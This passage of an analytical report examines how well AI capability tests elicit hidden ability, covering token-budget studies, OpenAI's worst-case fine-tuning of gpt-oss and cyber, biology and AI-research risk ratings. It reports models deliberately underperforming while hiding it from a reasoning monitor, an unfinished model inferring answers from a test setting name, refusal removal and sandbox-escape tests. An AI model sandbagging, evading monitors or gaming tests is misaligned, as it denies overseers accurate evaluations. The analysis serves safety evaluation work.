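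Training makes the overstatement worse. Developers can train models on nearly any task that software can grade, so models have had a lot of practice at work resembling the benchmarks. METR notes that to avoid an overestimate, testers would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for their own training, which is hard. Heavy training also leaves less for testers to gain through elicitation, which may be one reason a much larger token budget raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by only 0.3 points, as described earlier.

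In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used general benchmark scores to estimate models' time horizons at an 80 percent success rate, then compared these estimates with horizons based on real work inside AI companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

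Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to real work, but the ratios probably exaggerate the difference in capability. An 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose 15 percent of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as written or depend on a file that the agent can't open. The agent then has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent of tasks are like this, no 80 percent horizon exists, however capable the model is. METR's time-horizon tasks come with clear instructions, and METR tries to fix broken ones before it reports results.

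Some of those failures are spurious in METR's sense, but others reflect a real weakness, because a good human researcher would notice the missing file and ask for it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Engineering, experiments and ideas

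Tests of AI research probably still miss more capability in some parts of the work than in others. The clearest evidence of a gap between measured and actual capability is in engineering, where o1's PaperBench score nearly doubled with a different scaffold. But developers have probably closed much of that gap, because engineering also has the most training, the fastest feedback and the most daily use.

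Extra attempts at medium-length engineering tasks raise scores only to a limited extent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never on another third and sometimes on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, its pass@1 would be 50 percent, and repetition could raise it to about 67 percent but no higher, because GPT-5 failed the remaining tasks in every run. Software projects that would take people weeks likely have more headroom, since few testers pay for runs that long.

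Tests plausibly miss the most capability in experiments. Experiments take a long time to produce results, each attempt is expensive, and testers have tried few scaffolds or budgets. The failures also look partly fixable. Agents stop with hours left, abandon a sound method after a few bad runs, or mistake noise for progress. A scaffold could require every promising result to be repeated, set aside time for finding errors, and compare each new method with the old one on the same budget. These rules would lower some reported scores, but they could also stop an agent from wasting its budget on a method that doesn't work.

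A developer can find out how much these changes help, because it has the chips and a commercial reason to try. Its experiments therefore leave less headroom than an outside tester's, though a company in a hurry may never compare results with and without the changes on the same model.

How well models choose ideas is the hardest part to judge. More tokens produce more ideas, but someone has to recognise the good ones. If each idea independently has a 1 percent chance of being useful, a model that writes 100 has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one useful idea. But if it can't tell which ideas are useful and picks one at random, it still has only a 1 percent chance of picking a useful one. METR's results suggest that the models were weak at both producing and recognising good ideas, since they produced no useful evaluation designs and were worse than people at scoring arguments.

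An expert could pick out the useful idea instead. Reading all 100 ideas at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, which may be worthwhile for a company if the useful one saves months of work. A test in which the model works alone would miss that benefit. It is unknown whether better elicitation can give a model the judgement to choose for itself, and a failure to choose well should count as stronger evidence of a real limit than an abandoned training run.

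## What happens when the same effort is applied to several domains?

Most re-runs have covered one domain each. Google rebuilt a set of memory-flaw tests, Palisade improved an agent for hacking exercises, and OpenAI changed a scaffold for reproducing machine-learning papers. If separate re-runs show a larger gap in cyber than in biology, testers may have worked harder on cyber. A fair comparison would give the same models the same extra effort in every domain. Nobody has published one that covers all the hazardous domains, but AISI came close in 2026 and OpenAI in 2025.

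### One protocol on seven benchmarks

In AISI's budget study, McFadyen and colleagues compared results across five benchmarks outside cyber. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had the same simple scaffold, a very large token budget, automatic summaries when its context filled up, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. It made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts it was told whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it was told only that the submission had been received.

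The team then added AISI's existing results on 71 hacking exercises and its 32-step company network, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The cyber results came from a partly different set of models, which were always told whether they had succeeded, so comparisons with cyber are less exact than comparisons among the other five benchmarks.

The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from its usual level to the study's limit. The fourth column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. In TerminalBench, a model does tasks through a command line.

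| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still rising at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 10 times | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 78 times | 11.9 | 6.3 | One of six without feedback, two with |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 1.0 | Some, with no clear pattern |
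| HealthBench | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

The total gain on TerminalBench was nearly as small as on SWE-Bench Pro, but its budget grew by only about 40 percent. Relative to the increase in budget, TerminalBench scores rose faster than those on Humanity's Last Exam.

The usual budget is also uncertain. The TerminalBench leaderboard limits time instead of tokens, allowing between ten minutes and 3.3 hours per task. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens and used the top of that range as the baseline for measuring the gain. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks probably get a budget nearer the bottom.

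AISI's summary of the work compares more similar ranges. Increasing the token budget from 1 to 10 million raised scores on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent, while increasing it from 1 to 5 million raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22 percent. Larger budgets therefore did improve the software scores, but testers had already obtained most of that improvement.

It is hard to measure in general how many more tokens past tests should have used. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources that described runs of these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

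### What the slope at the limit measures

McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a model would keep improving by the slope of its score over the second half of the token budget, measured in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a slope below one point as weak growth. By this measure, all ten models tested on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, but none of the six tested on HealthBench were.

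A threshold of one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget is easy to meet. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, so a model passes if its score rises by 0.3 points between half the budget and the full budget. Each model had 355 runs on the hacking exercises (71 tasks, five attempts each), so one success is worth 0.28 points, and two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for the score to count as still rising. The score also can't fall, because a success still counts whatever happens later in the run. The ten-out-of-ten result is good evidence that some headroom remained, but it doesn't show how much.

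The flat curve on HealthBench is also weaker evidence than it looks. A separate program ended a run when the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. This ended nearly every HealthBench run, and at most 0.5 percent reached the 10-million-token limit, so the test hardly measured what millions of tokens of further work could achieve. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34 percent of the runs without feedback used the whole budget.

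Starting over helped much more on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50 to 78 percent, the largest gain of this kind in the study. An answer counted as good if it scored at least 0.38 out of 1, the median.

Some of that gain may be grading error. A small model graded the answers, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are as often too high as too low, but that is true only of an average, not of the best of ten attempts. If an answer deserves a score of 0.20 and the errors are independent, it has about a 23 percent chance of passing in one attempt and a 92 percent chance of passing at least once in ten. The real effect is probably smaller, since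 the errors tended to cluster on particular questions.

### Why "agentic" is a poor predictor

Scores rose by about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that models answered without tools, and by 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, an agentic programming test. Ranking these benchmarks on the assumption that agentic tasks had the most headroom would therefore have been wrong.

The size of the earlier budgets explains part of this, and the rest seems to depend on whether a model can check its own work. In a hacking exercise, the model can run an attack and see whether it finds the flag. In a HealthBench conversation, it can't find out which of the physicians' criteria it has missed, so a 625-fold increase in budget produced almost no gain. A model can also run and test programs, but SWE-Bench Pro's usual budget was already up to 16 million tokens. Large gains seem to require both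 a way to check the work and a budget that was previously too small.

Humanity's Last Exam falls in between. The models had no tools, but the questions have exact answers, which more reasoning can sometimes reach or rule out. The larger budget added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they were not. Someone asking a model a hard scientific question usually has no answer key, so their gain would be closer to 8.3 points.

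Even 8.3 points may be too high for such a user, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. The user would still have to pick out the right one. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the answers recovered much of this difference on some benchmarks.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

OpenAI had earlier applied a different kind of effort to two domains. In August 2025 it was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone train the model further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled adversary could make it. They assumed the adversary had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and at least $1 million of computing, and they used OpenAI's own training methods. They first produced a version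 that no longer refused requests, then trained one model for biology, with web search, and another for hacking, with a command line, web search and 264 practice exercises.

Performance improved more in biology. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the expert baseline of 20 percent. The biology version still fell short of experts on ProtocolQA, although the team had added training data on faulty protocols to address that weakness. Asking for many answers and taking the most common one didn't help on the tacit-knowledge test.

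Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to web search and the removal of refusals. A refusal is a spurious failure in METR's sense, so a large part of this gain was in access to knowledge the model already had.

Neither removing refusals nor adding web search could do much for cyber performance. The released model had never refused the hacking tests. Even after training with web search, the hacking version didn't try to search in 74 percent of cases, and its searches found something helpful in only 4 percent.

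Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, the model finished three points below OpenAI's o3. The team also tried training it on another model's successful solutions, and having it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than four points.

Every model scored zero on five cyber ranges without hints. The paper suggests that some runs succeeded with hints, but the model card says that no model solved a range even with them.

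Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, guessed an answer too early or abandoned a promising approach. The researchers were not surprised that some extra practice on hacking exercises failed to fix these problems, because the model already had extensive general training as an agent.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

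Repeating the attempt was another option, and Wallace and colleagues estimated how far it could go by fitting a curve to the scores they had:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 10 percent chance per attempt has a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once after about 13 attempts. If α is 0.5, because the model keeps making the same mistakes, it needs about 173 attempts.

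Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 percent on the professional exercises. OpenAI normally ran 16 attempts per exercise. If the estimate is based on those runs, it extrapolates to more than twenty times as many attempts, so the exact number deserves little weight. Wallace and colleagues thought that a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

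Outside reviewers had pressed for more elicitation. METR (2025) made seven recommendations and counted five as implemented. OpenAI declined a recommendation to use a stronger scaffold in all its evaluations because its partial experiments suggested little more to gain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic and that other researchers had obtained better results by dividing the work among several agents.

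### Why cyber gained so little in 2025 and so much in 2026

Seven months later, AISI and Irregular reported large gains from bigger budgets. The two findings are compatible because the 2026 results came from newer models and a different kind of effort.

AISI saw weaknesses in earlier models, such as losing track of their work, that closely resemble the habits that held back gpt-oss. Newer models have fewer of these weaknesses. McFadyen and colleagues compared the models' release dates with how steeply their scores rose, using a rank correlation in which 1 means every newer model had a steeper rise than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking exercises and −0.07 on HealthBench.

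The type of extra effort also differed. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss, let it choose among actions and estimated the effect of more attempts, but did not report letting a single attempt run much longer. The model can read about 131,000 tokens at once, and they describe no way to continue once that space is full. AISI's runs used compaction to continue past that limit.

A longer run might have helped even in 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 and used for comparison by Wallace and colleagues, was one of the ten models whose scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. A model of that generation could therefore already gain from longer runs when OpenAI tested gpt-oss, although gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and might have gained less.

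Because the weights of gpt-oss are public, anyone can run it on the same exercises with a 50-million-token budget to see how much of the later improvement came from longer runs and how much from better models. If its score rose by 15 points, for example, that would demonstrate a gap in OpenAI's original tests. If its score didn't change, better models would explain nearly all the difference.

Such a test would probably not change OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below its High level for cyber. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released a month later, levelled off on AISI's company network without finishing the attack, even with a very large budget. But the limit of four points comes from particular methods applied to one model, so it is poor evidence that there is little room for improvement in cyber.

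### The domains that neither study covers

Neither study measured the effect of extra effort on chemistry or AI research, or on biology tasks that need more tools than a web browser. The nearest substitutes are these:

| Domain | McFadyen and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | 71 hacking exercises and one range | Hacking exercises and five ranges |
| Written biology | Nothing direct; HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam are nearest | Eight question sets |
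| Biology with software tools | Nothing direct; TerminalBench is nearest | Web search only |
| Chemistry | Nothing direct; Humanity's Last Exam is nearest | Some training data, but no separate test |
| AI research | Nothing direct; TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are nearest | Left out of the worst-case training |

Some of these substitutes are poor. Advising a patient is quite different from working out why an experiment failed, so the flat HealthBench curve is weak evidence about laboratory advice. SWE-Bench Pro covers the programming in AI research but not the experiments or the choice of ideas.

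OpenAI left AI research out of its worst-case training because gpt-oss was far from the High level and had already been trained on many software and research problems. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected the remaining elicitation gap to be small. This is plausible, but they did not measure the gap, and a simple scaffold change had nearly doubled o1's score on PaperBench.

For biology, the model card mentions agent-based exercises by SecureBio but gives no scores for them. A newer benchmark, *ABC-Bench* (2026), would be well suited to a budget study. It was designed to give agents a range of tools, with each task representing one step on a path to serious harm. It was also designed to let testers run many assessments quickly, and a study like AISI's requires thousands of runs. Running *ABC-Bench* under AISI's protocol would show whether biology with tools behaves more like the hacking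 exercises or more like HealthBench.

Chemistry has one small comparison of its own. Meta's 2026 safety report on its Muse Spark model gives scores with and without Contemplating, a mode in which several agents reason in parallel. Three of the tests come from WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, so the model, the change and the format are the same in all three domains:

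| WMDP questions | Standard mode | Contemplating | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 88.4 | 90.3 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Chemistry | 85.6 | 87.2 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Cyber | 89.8 | 91.1 | 1.3 | 13% |

The gains on the three tests are nearly identical, with cyber's the smallest. One model's scores can't establish a general rule, and scores on all three tests were already close to the maximum. Still, the larger gains for cyber seen in other studies disappear here, where cyber is also tested with multiple-choice questions.

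In Meta's results, the effect of Contemplating differed by almost nine points between biology tests, compared with 0.6 between domains within WMDP. Contemplating added 6.4 points on ProtocolQA, 5.2 on SecureBio's test about human pathogens and 2.2 on the VCT, but scores on SecureBio's molecular biology test fell by 2.4.

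## Were risk ratings raised because of better models or better testing?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI raised its risk ratings in all three domains it tracks: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar steps in some of these domains. A higher rating for a new model may only mean that the new model is better. It shows that earlier tests missed hidden capability only if an old model also does better when someone retests it.

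### The record so far

The table lists the main decisions and the reasons developers gave for them in their announcements and safety reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) give the fullest accounts of the most recent decisions.

| Date | Model | Decision | Reason the developer gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Early warning for cyber, below the threshold itself | A later version might reach the threshold within months |
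| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Stronger safeguards for biological and chemical risk | Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed them |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | High for biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Early warning for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risk | It had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios |
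| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Below High in all three domains | It stayed below High in biology and cyber even after worst-case training |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | High for cyber, a first for OpenAI | Precaution, because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Very low risk of catastrophe from automated research | Evidence that included a survey of staff |
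| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | High for cyber and for biology and chemistry | It did not reach High for AI research |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, still in development (OpenAI) | Possibly Critical for cyber | Early results and expert assessments meant that OpenAI could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical for cyber; High for biology and chemistry; below High for AI research | It wrote working attacks on well-protected software; precaution in biology |
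| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | High for AI research; other ratings unchanged | It met the threshold, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not |
| 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research | Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved |

Developers often raised ratings as a precaution, especially in biology. OpenAI also gave its first High rating for cyber as a precaution. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes how OpenAI extended the safeguards it had developed for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, to the general-purpose GPT-5.4 a month later.

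The three companies' decisions aren't equivalent. Google's early warnings come before its thresholds. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so a reader who looked only for formal ratings could miss Mythos Preview's success on "The Last Ones".

### Telling progress from headroom

Suppose a developer tests an old model with one setup and a new model with a better one. As before, A(M, s) is the success rate of model M under setup s. The rise between the two tests then has two parts:

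A(new, s₂) − A(old, s₁) = [A(new, s₂) − A(old, s₂)] + [A(old, s₂) − A(old, s₁)]

The first bracket compares two models under the same setup, so it measures progress. The second compares one model under two setups, so it is a demonstrated gap. The tasks have to stay the same throughout.

In an invented example, the threshold for a higher risk rating is 50 percent. The old model scored 20 percent with the old test setup, and the new model scores 70 percent with a better one. If the old model scores 35 percent when retested with the better setup, then 15 points of the rise came from better testing and 35 from a better model, and the old model's rating was right. If it scores 55 percent, then 35 points came from better testing, and the old model had been above the threshold all along. The developer would announce the same new rating in both cases, so readers can't tell from the announcement alone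 whether the old model was rated correctly.

Precaution is a third reason for raising a rating, separate from better models and better testing. A developer that raises a rating whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold is acting on the top of its range of estimates, not the middle. If it thinks a model's real ability could be 15 points above its score, a score of 36 is enough for the higher rating when the threshold is 50. If it later widens that margin to 20 points, a model that scored 31 gets the higher rating too, although neither the model nor the test has changed.

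Ratings often rise for several reasons at once. OpenAI rated its o3 model below High in April 2025. Three months later it released ChatGPT Agent, which combined a newly trained model with a browser and a command line, and as a precaution it treated the agent as High. We can't tell from the change in rating how much the model, the tools and the caution each contributed. Running o3 with the same tools on the same biology tests would help separate the effect of the tools from that of the model, but it wouldn't settle how cautious OpenAI should have been.

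### From possibly Critical to Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber risk, and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold.

Of the cases in the table, this one comes closest to a rating that rose because of testing. But OpenAI had never given Astra a lower rating, so the new tests replaced uncertainty with evidence instead of correcting a negative finding. The model may also have changed, since OpenAI held back some of its training that summer but continued smaller-scale work.

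OpenAI had changed its tests as well. It retired its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench because models were scoring too close to the maximum, and adopted several harder benchmarks. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's published scores from July with Astra's from September would therefore mix a new model with new tests. OpenAI and Irregular avoided this by running both models on the new ones:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
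| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking out of restricted software environments | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Evasion tasks: avoiding detection, average success rate | 51% | 52% |

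These differences reflect progress in the models. A larger budget for Sol probably wouldn't close the gap on SRE-Bench, because Sol had already used about four times as many output tokens as Astra. But the progress was uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the evasion results as essentially unchanged.

Astra's perfect score on another benchmark, ExploitBench, is less informative. The model has to exploit known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from its training and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

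The tests closest to the definition of Critical had no such comparison. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra got no expert advice, but it could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it gained higher privileges in less than 12 hours.

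OpenAI reported no attempt by Sol on either target. Astra's results are strong evidence that it belongs at Critical, but they don't establish that Sol belongs below that level. OpenAI could test this by giving Sol the same versions of the software, 64 assistants and 41 hours. Sol's poor results on the other tests suggest that it would fail, but those tests used much less elaborate elicitation.

In its own tests, however, Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular may have used better-protected targets than OpenAI did, or given the model less time and fewer assistants.

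### Zero Energy: the same test for three models

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, offers a cleaner comparison. AISI spent five months building this simulated company network with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path, and it follows many recommended security practices.

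| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The difference between Sol and the two Astra models is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate is probably above 78 percent. A model with a 50 percent chance of success on each run would fail five in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

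Better testing can't explain the difference either, because all three models faced the same test. The difference therefore belongs in the first bracket of the formula. Sol might still have some headroom on Zero Energy, since a different scaffold or a hint from an expert might help it succeed. But for headroom to explain the whole result, the setup would have to prevent Sol from succeeding even once while allowing both Astra models to succeed every time. Meta's 2024 tests did hide real differences between models, but only because nearly every model scored close to zero, whereas capable models can clearly succeed on Zero Energy.

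AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The team had underestimated how quickly models would improve, which is a different mistake from failing to elicit what an existing model can do.

The two Astra models have the same success rate and the same Critical rating, so the progress between them appears only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have solved the range more often than not. Readers might then have concluded from the large difference in success rates that GPT-6 Astra usually couldn't do the task, when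 the time limit had hidden some of its capability.

The result has three important caveats, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also stresses:

- **Safeguards off:** AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The runs measure what the models can do, and say little about what a member of the public could get them to do.
- **No defenders:** No security team was watching the network. Astra did no better than Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks, so live defenders might remove much of its advantage.
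- **Unintended starting access:** A setup error gave the models a head start. If Sol had the same head start, the comparison between models still holds, but the range was easier than AISI intended, and nobody knows how often the Astra models would have succeeded without the error.

The Zero Energy results can't have caused the Critical rating, because AISI published them three months after OpenAI made its decision. AISI's view that they support the rating is still useful, since it comes from a different tester using a different target. The range also serves as a retest of two released models. GPT-6 Astra kept its rating, and nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggested that OpenAI should have rated that model higher in July.

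### When a changed score means neither

Some scores change because the grading changed, rather than because of a better model or better elicitation. OpenAI slightly revised how it scores ExploitBench, which raised scores overall. It also found that the public grading program for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws, couldn't always trace an attack to the right flaw, so it added an agent to check the work. If a change like this raises Sol's score, the old grading may have marked correct work as wrong, but Sol's work is the same as before.

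Refusals can have a similar effect in biology. GPT-6 Astra refused so many of the tacit-knowledge questions that its score was 63 percent if refusals counted as wrong and 90 percent if they counted as right. OpenAI says most of the large jumps in its adjusted biology scores came from safety training, which made the model refuse more often.

Differences in testing can also hide progress. On the six ReproBAIT tasks that SecureBio used to compare the two models, GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards scored 83 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69 percent. But SecureBio's report on Sol, two months earlier, gave it an average of 82 percent, presumably on a different mix of tasks. Anyone comparing that average with Astra's score would see almost no improvement.

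### Ratings that stayed the same

gpt-oss-120b is the clearest case of a model whose rating stayed the same under better elicitation. After the worst-case training, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still placed it below High in both biology and cyber. The training had revealed a gap in biology, but not one large enough to cross a threshold. The rating for AI research was tested less thoroughly because OpenAI left that domain out of the training.

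OpenAI has rated its leading models High for biology and chemistry since ChatGPT Agent, through more than a year of new releases. The rating has stayed the same partly because the levels are far apart. A model can become much more helpful to a novice without reaching Critical, which concerns help for experts or work done without human involvement.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three Critical-level biology tests and added a third new one. The new tests use unpublished laboratory data, for example on how changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on at least two of them. Sol, like Astra, stayed well below the warning scores, so retesting it with new tasks gave no reason to move it to Critical. But the warning scores are provisional. OpenAI set them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them as it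 learns more.

The protein-binding test, one of the two that OpenAI dropped, had a fault that could have made models look more capable than they were. Models weren't supposed to know that only one of the five proteins was correct, but some unfinished versions of Astra inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true". The released model nevertheless scored zero.

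GPT-6.2 Astra also kept the High rating. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct increase in biological capability. A finding of no clear increase is harder to trust if a model can underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told them to hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. These runs show that OpenAI would probably have missed it if Astra had done this without being told to, but they don't show that it ever did.

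None of the decisions in the table lowered the rating of an existing model. In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 with lighter safeguards than it had given Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier, but Haiku was a smaller, less capable model. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology partly because it can't rule out that the model would help a novice in the laboratory, and it notes that further trials with people might change that conclusion. If OpenAI lowered the rating after such a trial, the reduction would come from better testing of the same model.

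### The new rating for AI research

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI research only two months after it had placed GPT-6 Astra below that level. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol didn't. If both models took the same tests, the difference in their results comes from the models. But that comparison can't show why GPT-6.2 Astra was rated higher than GPT-6 Astra. To find out, OpenAI would need to run the older model with the November setup.

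Such a retest could matter, because GPT-6 Astra may have been close to the threshold. In September it scored 78.05 percent on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, equivalent to fixing 32. OpenAI described this as below its warning score for High. A scaffold that helped Astra fix three more bugs would raise its score to about 85 percent. If the warning score lies between those two figures, a modest improvement in elicitation could have pushed Astra past it. However, OpenAI considers several tests together, so passing the warning score on one test wouldn't determine the rating.

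The tests have changed in this domain as well. OpenAI previously dropped one set of research questions after finding that models couldn't solve some of them under the test conditions. Such questions lower every model's score, so removing them can exaggerate a new model's improvement unless someone rescores the old model without them.

A developer can also change its rating for AI research without running a new test, by looking at its own pace of progress. Anthropic uses a doubling of that pace as a threshold. If METR and Anthropic measure from the same starting pace, a doubling falls within METR's October 2026 interval for Anthropic, and the rating depends on how much uncertainty Anthropic is willing to accept.

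### Do the ratings rank the domains?

OpenAI first rated a model High in biology, in July 2025, then in cyber seven months later and in AI research nine months after that. This order doesn't reliably show how much capability the tests in each domain missed, because the thresholds aren't equally demanding and OpenAI raised the biology rating as a precaution, before it had definitive evidence. Caution is more attractive in biology, where a decisive test would need people, a laboratory and months of work, than in cyber, where OpenAI could watch a model break into a browser.

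For cyber, there is strong evidence that better models explain the rise from High to Critical, because several testers ran the older model under the same conditions and it did much worse. For biology, precaution explains the original rise to High better than any measured gap does. For AI research, the published comparison between the two GPT-6.2 models does not establish how much of the new rating came from progress since September.

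The table lists no rating that was raised because an older model did better on a retest. This is weak evidence against hidden capability, because developers seldom retest older models with their best elicitation. Google's Naptime re-run and AISI's budget studies found large gaps in cyber, but they were not part of this rating process. A ranking based on ratings would need the same retest in every domain. Each time a developer raised a rating, it would run the previous model with the new tools, budget and number of attempts, and report whether that model also crossed the threshold.

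## What does a short testing window cost in each domain?

Re-running an old model takes time, and outside testers often have too little time to test even the new one. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter and that the short deadlines affected OpenAI's own staff as well as outside groups.

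Testers often describe their access in more detail than their time. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the final model, a railfree version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, but does not give the number of days it had. SecureBio had four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, so they could start some of their work before the final model existed.

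Some assessments have had more time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a four-week window. One METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. But these exercises examined whether agents might act against their developers and whether anyone would notice, not how much help a model could give a hacker or a biologist.

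### A seven-day example

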